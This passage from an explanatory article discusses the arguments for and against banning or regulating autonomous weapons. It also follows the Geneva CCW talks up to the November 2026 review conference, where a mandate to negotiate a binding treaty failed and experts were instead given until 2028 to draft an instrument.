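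One weakness of the comparison is that the United States could give up biological weapons without losing much on the battlefield, whereas armies want autonomous weapons because they are useful in ordinary combat. Slijper acknowledges that autonomous weapons react faster than people, keep soldiers out of danger, and can still operate where remote control is impossible.

### Is existing law enough?

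Governments that oppose a treaty argue that the law of war already covers these weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. These duties apply to every weapon, so using an autonomous weapon in a crowded town is already illegal if it cannot meet them there. A ban might lead to more civilian deaths if such weapons can meet these duties better than frightened soldiers. The United States argued in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that autonomy could protect civilians by making attacks more accurate. Nonbinding rules are also attractive because states can revise them as the technology changes, and because governments unwilling to sign a treaty may still accept them.

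There is also a military worry that an army which promised to keep an operator in charge of each attack could lose the use of its drones whenever the enemy jammed the radio link. An enemy outside the treaty would not have this problem.

Campaigners reply that the law of war depends on human judgement. They doubt that software can assess whether an attack is proportionate, because that depends on context, such as what a building is used for or why people have gathered there. They also argue that if a machine kills the wrong people in a way nobody intended or foresaw, it is unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer should be held responsible. Their moral objection is that no machine, however accurate, should decide to kill a person. PAX calls this "digital dehumanisation".

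The answer to the argument about accuracy probably depends on the target. Recognising an incoming missile over the sea is much easier than telling a fighter from a farmer, which is a reason to regulate some weapons and ban others, as PAX proposes. The claim that existing law is sufficient is less convincing, because states do not agree on how much human control that law requires. A treaty could settle that question. But compliance with a treaty or nonbinding rules would be hard to verify, because a change of software could let a drone that needed an operator's approval operate without it.

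### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate agreements called protocols. They held eight meetings on the subject between 2014 and 2019, after which Human Rights Watch counted 97 countries that had publicly set out their views. Twenty-nine states had called for a ban by November 2019.

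Support has grown a good deal since. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution that Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cites as evidence of broad support for international controls. Halfway through the CCW's review conference the next month, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These figures are not directly comparable with the 29, since a state may want binding rules without wanting a ban. A majority is also not enough in the CCW, where all 128 member states have to agree.

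Before the conference, which was due to run from 16 to 20 November, there were several proposals for what should follow it:

| Proposal | Timetable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of negotiation | a draft protocol in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee concerned | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | a draft protocol by 2028 |
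| United States | five years | a nonbinding agreement |

Schialer proposed the negotiations the seven countries wanted, but with an extra year to finish them. Løvold describes both plans, and *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports the American one.

The conference overran, with talks continuing through the night. Just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the attempt to agree to negotiate a binding treaty failed because of Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The member states instead gave their group of experts two years, until 2028, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The word "instrument" leaves open whether the result will be binding, whereas "protocol" would have pointed to a treaty. The experts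 are also to make a recommendation on that question, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a report on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

Accounts of the outcome range from a collapse to an advance. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) is more accurate. Since 2023 the experts had been instructed only to formulate elements of an instrument, so a mandate to write the instrument itself is a small step forward. The rule that stopped a stronger mandate in November will still apply in 2028, when a single state could again block a treaty. According to the Guardian, the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years.

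States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. They would not need Russia's consent and could finish sooner. But Russia and the United States would very likely stay out, and their armed forces are among those a treaty on autonomous weapons would most need to restrain. Supporters would have to hope that the treaty influenced states that had not joined, through stigma, as Beenes had argued the nuclear ban treaty could. It would at least give campaigners a legal standard, which they lacked in 2019, to raise with technology companies and the banks that finance them.
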